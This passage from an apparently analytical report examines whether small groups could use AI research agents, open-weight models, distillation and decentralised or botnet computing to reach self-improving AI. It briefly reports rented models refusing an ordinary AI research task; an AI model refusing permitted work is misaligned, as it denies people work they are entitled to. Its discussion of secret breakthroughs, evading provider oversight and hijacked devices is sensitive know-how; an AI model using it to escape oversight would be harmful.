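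The most thoroughly studied case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half in less than two years. Two of the most prolific told METR that they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing in total, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contest also produced the Muon optimizer, which was devised by people rather than AI agents. Many developers have since adopted Muon for other models, which shows that an idea from a small training run can matter well beyond it.

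In July, METR (2026) reported how much AI agents could improve on the contest's record from March. Each agent had 32 H100s and up to $10,000 for chips and model use over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR retested them. METR estimates, very roughly, that people achieve a 1% gain for every $2,500 of labour, or 4% for $10,000. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. The Decoder points out that METR did not test newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

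The AI company Prime Intellect spent more and got a similar result. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents ran about 10,000 experiments on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. They used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost $35,000 even at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100. The record fell from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Staff intervened about 100 times, often to check on progress, and Claude sat idle for about 22 hours in its first run because it kept stopping to ask for instructions. When Prime Intellect told the agents to use only new ideas, they couldn't improve on the starting point.

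Gains become harder to find on larger problems. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed image classifiers. About a third of its ideas helped on small image datasets, but only 2 of 18 helped on ImageNet, a much larger one, where accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%. Anthropic had a similar problem in an April experiment on AI safety. Its agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak model and a strong one, compared with 23% for two people working for about a week, but Winsome Marketing notes that the findings did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

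### A finished model for $12,000

The closest that agents have come to replacing a whole team is in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a total of 32 chips and the raw version of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents chose the training data, wrote the training programs and built on each other's models, without any research advice from people. After 104 hours, and about $12,000 for chips and model use, their model was about as good as Alibaba's own finished version:

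| Model | Six tests the agents could see | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Qwen3-4B | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' version | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's version, July 2025 | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents had no information about the hidden tests, so they couldn't have tuned the model to them. A few people with a modest budget could now do this work, which until recently took a skilled team.

The agents depended on what larger organisations had already made. Alibaba had trained the raw model, and stronger models had written much of the public data the agents used. Zhou and colleagues found little variety in the agents' research, which they attribute to all four agents being copies of one model. Within an hour, all four had started building on the same public collection of worked-out reasoning, and they tried few alternatives. They noticed when data had the wrong format or length but seldom checked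 whether the answers in it were right.

### What large labs get from agents

The large labs use agents far more heavily. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. A group of five could match the median for about $750,000 over 250 working days, not including chips for experiments. That would be expensive for hobbyists but easily affordable for a funded start-up.

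OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. In roughly the first half of 2026, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these figures. Anthropic made a similar point in August, when Claude led about a quarter of its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

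Agents do not speed research up more partly because they have little data about how research goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues observe that published reports usually give the final recipe and leave out the search that led to it. That search is most of the work, and the speedrun contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A small group lacks a lab's record of its own failures and has to learn mostly from other people's successes. This may change as more groups follow Prime Intellect in publishing complete logs of their agents' experiments.

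Long experiments are a harder limit. An agent that gets a result every ten minutes can make 100 attempts in 17 hours. If every attempt meant training a leading model for three months, 100 attempts in a row would take 25 years. Researchers avoid this by testing on small models first, but METR notes that testing a new training method on a leading model may take millions of dollars' worth of compute, which a small group couldn't afford however good its agents were.

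### Renting a model or running one

Small groups can get an AI researcher in two ways. They can rent a leading model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or they can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips. Open-weight models are some months behind the leaders, but Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* suggests that the best one is already a capable researcher. In August 2026 the company gave 18 models the step-counting version of the speedrun, with eight H200s for each run and no internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. A selection of the results shows how much the models differed:

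| Model | Anyone can download it | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | no | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | yes | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yes | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.7 | yes | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model ended up about 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs, for different lengths of time. Fable 5's best run lasted nearly nine days and Kimi K3's less than four. Even so, Kimi K3 did far better than its predecessor and about as well as Opus 5. No model found a fundamentally new method, and most found the same good ideas. The better models experimented more carefully, repeating tests with doubtful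 results and retrying ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe.

A group that rents access to a model can use the strongest ones on sale without owning the chips that run them. But the provider can monitor the group's requests, refuse them or close its account. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks, even though it was ordinary AI research. The group also doesn't have the model's parameters, so it can use the model to improve another one but can't freely retrain the one doing the research. To start its own self-improvement loop, it would have to build a model good enough to replace the one it rents.

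A group that runs its own model can change the model's parameters, and no provider can cut it off, but it needs more hardware. The eight H200s in Prime Intellect's test were for experiments, and the AI research agents ran elsewhere. A group running Kimi K3 on its own would need chips for both, and many more to retrain a model of that size.

Neither kind of group has publicly shown a loop in which each improved model does the research that produces the next. Karpathy's agent improved a model much smaller and weaker than itself, which is why Kahn says the experiment was not self-improvement. The agents in *Athanor* were copies of Opus 5.5. The model they finished has only 4 billion parameters and matches a version from July 2025, so it wouldn't be of much use in their place. A self-run group would come closer if it used Kimi K3 to improve Kimi K3, then had the new version carry out the next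 round. Tasks like those in TasteVal could then measure whether each version was a better researcher than the last, and whether the improvements were growing or shrinking.

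## How fast breakthroughs spread and who can copy them

AI agents on small budgets have so far mostly recombined ideas that other people published. Small groups get their starting models from others too, so how far they trail the large companies depends on how fast ideas spread. But if a small group made its own breakthrough, its rivals could copy it in the same way, which would work against the group.

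### How an idea gets out

Inventors often give their ideas away by publishing them. Google researchers described the Transformer in a paper in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released the first GPT, which used it. Companies have since become more secretive. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. They thought that by then improvements spread mainly when employees changed companies.

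In 2023 the French start-up Mistral drew researchers away from Meta's AI lab. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls this an exodus. That December, Mistral released Mixtral, an open-weight model that brought open models closer to GPT-4. Outsiders can't tell how much of Mixtral came from what those researchers had learned at Meta. Researchers also move in the other direction. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) notes that they often leave universities for companies with far more compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

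Outsiders can sometimes work out an idea from the finished product. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020 with only a rough description of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. According to Epoch AI, the team trained it for four weeks on 64 V100 chips and probably used about half as much compute as DeepMind. DeepMind published the full details on the same day as the team's paper, too late for the team to use them.

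### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are the best recent example of a major idea spreading. On some benchmarks they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and said little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and published the weights and a paper explaining the method.

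DeepSeek took DeepSeek-V3, a conventional language model it had finished a month earlier, and trained it on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the model attempted each problem 16 times, and the program compared each attempt's score with the average for that problem. Leaving aside formatting, which mattered less, if 4 of the 16 attempts were right, each right one would count for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. Training then made the model more likely to reason as it had in the successful attempts. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 problems each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human examples of good reasoning. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek added some example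 conversations and further rounds of training to produce R1.

R1 did not match o1 on everything. It started 12 points behind on a set of benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May, eight and a half months after o1-preview. Anthropic may have been much quicker. Ho has heard by word of mouth that it reproduced the idea about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

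Academics began copying R1 almost at once. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites two projects from January 2025. One was a public attempt by the company Hugging Face to rebuild R1. The other got similar reasoning from a 7-billion-parameter model using only 8,000 examples. Much cheaper versions followed, but their costs are easy to misread because each covers only the last step. The figures below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Olmo 3* (2025).

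| Model | What the developers started from | Cost of their step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | raw text | $5.6 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | $294,000 |
| DeepScaleR | a small model trained on R1's outputs | $4,500 |
| Olmo 3 Think | raw text | $2.75 million |

Turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 cost about a twentieth as much as V3's training run, and the V3 figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. DeepScaleR, an academic model, cost about 1/1,300 of what DeepSeek spent on the two runs together. Another academic model, Open-RS3, took 96 hours on an A40, a modest data-centre chip. But these academics were improving small models that already had some of R1's ability. Training Olmo 3, a fully open reasoning model, from raw text took 1,024 H100s for 56 days.

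A small group could copy one of the most important ideas in years for a few thousand dollars if someone else had already paid millions for the model it started from. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* describes the training in its full title as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". If that is right, this cheap training mostly brings out what the base model can already do, and a group with a weak base model would get little from it.

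### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a group copy abilities without knowing how the original developers produced them. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 of R1's outputs, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train several smaller models. Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
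| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over that text with the 32-billion-parameter model would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. DeepSeek paid about $1.5 million per 10^24 FLOP for V3 and R1. At that rate, the pass would cost a little over $1,000.

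Larger companies also use distillation, according to their rivals. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens that way. DeepSeek has said, according to Scientific American, that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs.

Ho guesses that distillation saves a company several times as much compute as it uses, though probably not ten times. It works less well for broad abilities than for particular benchmarks, and he would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills. A developer still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. A group that relies on distillation stays behind the model it copies and needs an idea of its own to overtake it.

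### How far open models trail closed ones

When a company releases a model's weights, others can use the model without training it themselves. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one test of web programming. Moonshot planned to release the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by how long ago a public closed model first had the same score. By that measure, Kimi K3 was about three months behind when its weights came out. Epoch AI uses a similar method with its own index, while two government bodies, America's CAISI and Britain's AISI, run their own tests.

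| Date | Measured by | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | many benchmarks, average | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | same index, average since January | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3, many benchmarks | 95 days |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
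| 4 November 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, many benchmarks | 64 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, many benchmarks | 93 days |

The lag on broad benchmarks has ranged from two to four months in 2026, without a clear trend. It grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, which explains the whole difference between the last two rows.

The estimated lag of open models depends more on the choice of test than on the date. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are secret. For example, it solved 44% of a private set of programming tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 78%. *How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model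 to a public test, so the private results are probably a better guide to whether an open model could do research.

The lag may soon grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American labs have improved their defences against distillation. But Cloutier and colleagues find that open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before, though this trend rests on only three eras. In the latest, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

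All these figures compare models that the public can use. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 no more than about 114 days after finishing Claude Mythos. If the delay were that long now, the best open model would be nearly seven months behind a leading lab's best internal model.

A small group may not be able to run the best open model. On another index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Qwen 3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on a good personal computer, scores 20. The group also depends on wealthy companies continuing to give their models away. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta has wavered on releasing its own.

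### Why wider access doesn't close the gap

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that reaching a given capability costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a more capable model. Because everyone benefits from both, those with the most compute reach each new capability first, and others reach it later.

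Suppose three developers spend $150 million, $1.5 million and $15,000 on training, which buys 10^26, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP at DeepSeek's prices. Suppose also that an AI needs 10^27 FLOP of effective compute to do AI research without help, an invented figure that puts such an AI just out of the largest developer's reach. Then somebody publishes an insight that makes training 100 times as efficient, and afterwards software keeps improving tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for the present rate.

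| Developer | Effective compute today | With the shared insight | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 10^26 | 10^28 | 10^31 |
| Mid-sized company | 10^24 | 10^26 | 10^29 |
| Small group | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^27 |

The lab passes the threshold as soon as it trains a model with the insight. The company passes it a year later, and the small group two years after that. By then the lab has 10,000 times the effective compute it needed to pass the threshold. The table is the same whichever of them had the insight.

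In practice the lab would do better than this. Its budget would grow, as OpenAI's did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The lab could also use its automated researchers during those three years. And if the insight helped large training runs more than small ones, as the Transformer did, the gap would widen as soon as the insight was published.

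Pilz and colleagues write that smaller developers do catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives a useful advantage on that task. Such a ceiling would do little to help a small group hoping to start an intelligence explosion, because a ceiling low enough to let the group catch up would also end the explosion early.

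### If the group keeps its insight secret

A small group would benefit more from a breakthrough if it kept it secret. With a secret 100-fold gain, the group in the example would match the mid-sized company's effective compute but have only a hundredth of the lab's. A 100,000-fold gain would bring it to 10^27, which is past the threshold and ten times the lab's level. A gain that large is more than 100 times what Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer in the largest models. Even then, if the lab's software kept improving tenfold a year and the group's didn't, the lab would catch up in a year without learning the secret.

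A few people with no product and no publications could probably keep a breakthrough secret for longer than OpenAI kept the secret behind o1, because they wouldn't have to show anyone that it worked. OpenAI had to show customers that reasoning models worked, and Ho suggests that this kind of news alone helps other labs, because they put more effort into a problem once they know it has a solution.

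But it would also have little money. Matching the lab's training run would cost about $150 million, not including experiments. Investors do provide such sums (Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million), but they and their advisers would want to see what they were buying. Selling access to the model would let rivals study and distil it. Trading on financial markets might raise money more quietly. Pilz and colleagues note that a marginal advantage can be worth a lot there, and a trader doesn't have to explain where it came from. The group would still have to spend its profits on a great many chips without anyone wondering why.

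Other people might also find the idea independently. By mid-2024, before o1 came out, every major lab was publishing research on letting models think for longer, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If ten rival teams each had a 5% chance of finding an idea in any month, the chance that none of them had found it would be 13% after four months and 0.2% after a year. With only two teams looking in the right place, that chance would still be 29% after a year. A small group's secret would therefore last longest if the idea came from research that the labs neglect, such as the brain-like algorithms that Byrnes expects. An idea that the group got from a rented AI model would be less likely to stay secret, because most of the models in Prime Intellect's test found the same good ideas, and a lab can run the same model many more times.

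### If the outline is already known

Some people think there is no great secret left, because the outline of advanced AI is already widely known. For example, today's models are poor at learning on the job, but anybody who follows the field can list possible remedies. A model could keep notes and look them up, summarise its earlier work, or train on longer tasks, or its developers could retrain it regularly on its own experience. On this view, most of those who are behind lack only the compute to find out which combination works.

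Reasoning models support this view up to a point, since so many labs were close to the idea when OpenAI released o1. But a lab that knows the general idea still needs compute to work out the details. Ho reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that have had plenty of published work to copy, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. *Olmo 3* says that the theory of reinforcement learning is so undeveloped that finding the right settings for each new base model takes several experiments.

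If the outline really is known, a small group is unlikely to be first because it lacks computing power, the one thing that still matters, but it could follow later. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If software improves tenfold a year, a group with 1/10,000 of a lab's budget would need four years to match the lab's present model, and cheaper chips would cut that to about three and a half. Normally the large labs would have moved far ahead by then. But if they reached the threshold and agreed to stop there while methods and chips kept improving elsewhere, small groups would eventually be able to cross it.

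## How much computing can be gathered from scattered machines

A small group that can't buy enough chips might use other people's. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, with the largest data centres each holding less than 2%. Some of the rest may sit idle for long periods. Other possible sources are gaming computers in people's homes and the millions of cheap gadgets that criminals already control. To train one model on these machines, the group would have to make them work together over ordinary internet connections.

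### Why slow connections are a problem

Developers train a language model in many small steps. The simplest way to split the work among machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and different text to read. At each step, every machine calculates a change to each parameter, and the machines average their changes before continuing. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each change takes up two bytes, a full update is 200 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need about 22 hours to send one update. Over 100,000 steps, sending the updates alone would take about 250 years.

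A somewhat faster connection would still be too slow. Epoch AI assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second and calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take about 5,000 years. Servers in a data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes a second, so they could send the 200 gigabytes in several seconds.

### Exchanging less, and less often

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets "workers" run alone for long stretches. A worker can be one machine or a cluster with fast internal connections. Many later systems build on this method.

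1. Every worker starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy on its own text for 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each one calculates how far its parameters have moved and shares the difference.
4. The workers average these differences and use the result to update the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds.
5. Every worker takes the new shared model and starts again.

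With eight workers, this method gave a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 when the workers exchanged updates at every step, and it needed 500 times less communication. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Averaging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, the largest model had just 400 million parameters, and adding workers soon helped very little. Going from 8 to 64 took eight times as much computing and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to recruit thousands of machines.

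Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested larger models and averaged the workers' updates every 30 steps. With eight workers, the prediction error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two workers, the larger model did slightly better than with ordinary training. Epoch AI calculates from these results that splitting a run among eight workers is like losing a third of the computing. If the loss kept growing at the same rate, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 workers, so this estimate is very rough.

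Workers can also send smaller updates. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each worker send only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each. The worker kept track of what it left out and added most of it to later updates. This made updates 146 times smaller than full updates that use four bytes per parameter. In the example above, where parameters take two bytes, the same method would shrink each update from 200 gigabytes to 2.7.

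| Method, for 100 billion parameters at 20 megabits a second | Time to send one update | Total sending time over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full update at every step | 22 hours | 250 years |
| Full update every 500 steps, as in DiLoCo | 22 hours | 6 months |
| Compressed update every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B | 18 minutes | 6 weeks |

These times leave out downloading, which can take longer than uploading if each worker has to collect everybody else's updates.

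Newer methods hide some of the delay. Streaming DiLoCo sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, though a single slow connection can still delay every worker. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) simulated a worker with a tenth of the others' bandwidth and sped up training by letting workers exchange updates with one or two random partners instead of the whole group. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) had a central program merge whatever updates had arrived, so that no worker waited for another. With simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each breaking down about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional one that could continue without its broken chips. The models had up to 9 billion parameters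 and were about as good as conventionally trained ones. But the workers were eight groups of Google's data-centre chips, which are much more reliable than home computers.

Home computers also have too little memory for large models. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold less than an eighth of a 200-gigabyte model, even before counting the extra data that training requires. Pluralis Research gets around this by dividing the model's layers among machines, which pass intermediate results down a chain and corrections back up. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) compress these messages about 100 times in *Agora*. This arrangement suits larger models better, because widening a model increases the computing faster than it increases the size of the messages.

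### The largest runs so far

The table compares four decentralised runs with a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size Tillman gives for current leading models. The last column estimates the cost of each run at the rate DeepSeek paid for computing, about $1.5 million per 10^24 FLOP. The computing totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Machines | Parameters | Total FLOP | Share of 10^26 | Cost at DeepSeek's rate |
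|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 | $90,000 |
| Consilience (Nous Research), first run | supplied by approved participants | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/350 | $430,000 |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | about 160 B200s at once, from up to 20 participants | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/210 | $700,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | about 60 outside machines at once, plus 44 of the company's | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1/3,200 | $50,000 |

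Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that leading models such as Grok 4 used about a thousand times as much computing as the largest decentralised training runs. Covenant-72B has since become the largest such run, according to its developers. 0G Labs (2026) disputes this because it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. But the number of parameters alone doesn't show which run was larger, since the computing used also depends on how much text the model was trained on.

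Decentralised training can produce decent models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. But the version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four options.

Participants in Covenant-72B were each expected to have at least eight B200s, a newer data-centre chip than the H100, rather than gaming computers. At least 70 participants joined at some point, and the project used a blockchain to reward them. Anyone could take part, so the organisers had to detect cheating. They tested whether each update improved the model's predictions, and penalised participants whose updates helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them. Participants who had merely copied someone else's work would tend to fail this test.

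The participants probably also had very fast connections. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. These figures are inconsistent, because each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes and a participant had to download up to 19 of them. Finishing that in 70 seconds would require more than 4 gigabits a second. With thousands of participants, nobody could download every update, so the organisers would need servers to combine them first.

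Pluralis-8B came closer to using ordinary people's machines. It ran for 40 days in May and June 2026, mostly on gaming and workstation cards. Each machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection, so many home computers wouldn't have qualified. In total, 330 outside machines took part. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting returns, yet the model learned almost as well as one that Avraham and colleagues trained for comparison on a dedicated cluster. However, the company's own machines handled the first and last parts of the model and helped with the parts in between.

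At their advertised speeds, the cards used for Pluralis-8B could together do about 4 × 10^16 operations a second, but only 24% of that capacity went into training the model. For the parts that outside machines helped with, the figure was about 20%. Data centres also fall short of their peak speed, and Avraham and colleagues found the network 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. Even so, about 25 H100s in one place could have done the same work.

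A start-up could rent the computing power for any of these runs for less than $1 million, and would probably find that easier than recruiting strangers. For now, scattered machines are mainly useful to a group that has no money or doesn't want a cloud company to know what it is doing.

### How far volunteers could take it

Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems, including unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants, can be solved, but it doubts that anyone will collect enough machines this decade.

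Epoch AI may have underestimated how much slower Templar's network is than the largest data centres. It puts the network's speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of theirs. The batch sizes and timings in Lidin and colleagues' paper imply only about 9 × 10^16, in which case those data centres are more than 3,000 times as fast. The lower figure fits better with Epoch AI's conclusion that networks would have to grow about 30-fold to match Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far.

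Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. In early 2020, as people joined to help fight COVID-19, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, conservatively estimate that it peaked at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, with about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores. Epoch AI uses a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The difference may arise because the project converts the work of graphics cards into the larger number of operations an ordinary processor would need, as users explain in a forum thread called *Over 2 exaflops!*. In 100 days, the higher speed would supply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training runs of GPT-4's generation, and the lower speed about 9 × 10^24, less than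 a tenth of a leading run in 2026.

Even the lower figure overstates the computing available for training a model. Folding@home divides its simulations into independent jobs that take from tens of minutes to a few days, and a volunteer's computer contacts the project only at the start and end of each job. If one computer drops out, the others can carry on. Machines that train one model together depend on each other much more.

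Epoch AI also makes a comparison with Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a data centre that could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin attracted that much equipment by paying its owners, and a project that could do the same for AI would hardly be a small actor. Epoch AI concludes from the two comparisons that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large, and that runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much computing because they could also last longer. A run that much larger than Covenant-72B's would use roughly 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

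Better methods for training over long distances also help large companies. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, one such method. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between communities that train models over the internet and companies that spread one run across several of their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites.

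Some AI work is as easy to divide as protein simulation. In reinforcement learning, machines can attempt problems separately, using a copy of the model that is a few updates old, and send back only their attempts. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines or clusters to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines that made the attempts did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model. But the company went back to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor.

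A small group could get more compute for inference and experiments by spreading AI agents and small experiments across many machines, as long as each machine had enough memory for the model it was running. This would help much less with training a new large model, and the agents would have to run on small models, which are far weaker than the best open ones.

### What hijacked devices could supply

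Criminals can gather machines without volunteers. Researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin found a botnet, Kimwolf, of more than 1.8 million devices, mostly cheap television boxes, set-top boxes and tablets, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025). By January 2026 it had infected more than 2 million, according to Krebs on Security (2026). heise online's *Badbox 2.0* reports that another botnet, Badbox 2.0, had more than a million similar devices.

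These are large numbers of very weak computers. Assuming each television box can do 5 × 10^10 operations a second, 1.8 million of them have a peak speed of 9 × 10^16, equal to about 90 H100s, and would need 35 years to do 10^26 operations. If the boxes were ten times faster than assumed, they would still need three and a half years. Covenant-72B actually trained at about the same speed as the 9 × 10^16 peak, using 160 data-centre chips.

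A million gaming cards running at 10^14 operations a second each, roughly the speed of an RTX 4090, would supply about 1,100 times as much computing as the television boxes. A million older RTX 2080 Ti cards, which PCGamesN lists at 1.34 × 10^13 operations a second, would supply about 150 times as much. The table also shows how much computing there would be if only 20% of the peak were usable, as with the outside machines in the Pluralis run.

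| Machines | Peak FLOP/s | Time for 10^26 FLOP at peak | Time if 20% is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million television boxes (assumed speed) | 9 × 10^16 | 35 years | 176 years |
| Folding@home at its peak (conservative estimate) | 1 × 10^18 | 3 years | 16 years |
| A million RTX 2080 Ti cards | 1.3 × 10^19 | 12 weeks | 14 months |
| A million recent gaming cards | 10^20 | 12 days | 8 weeks |

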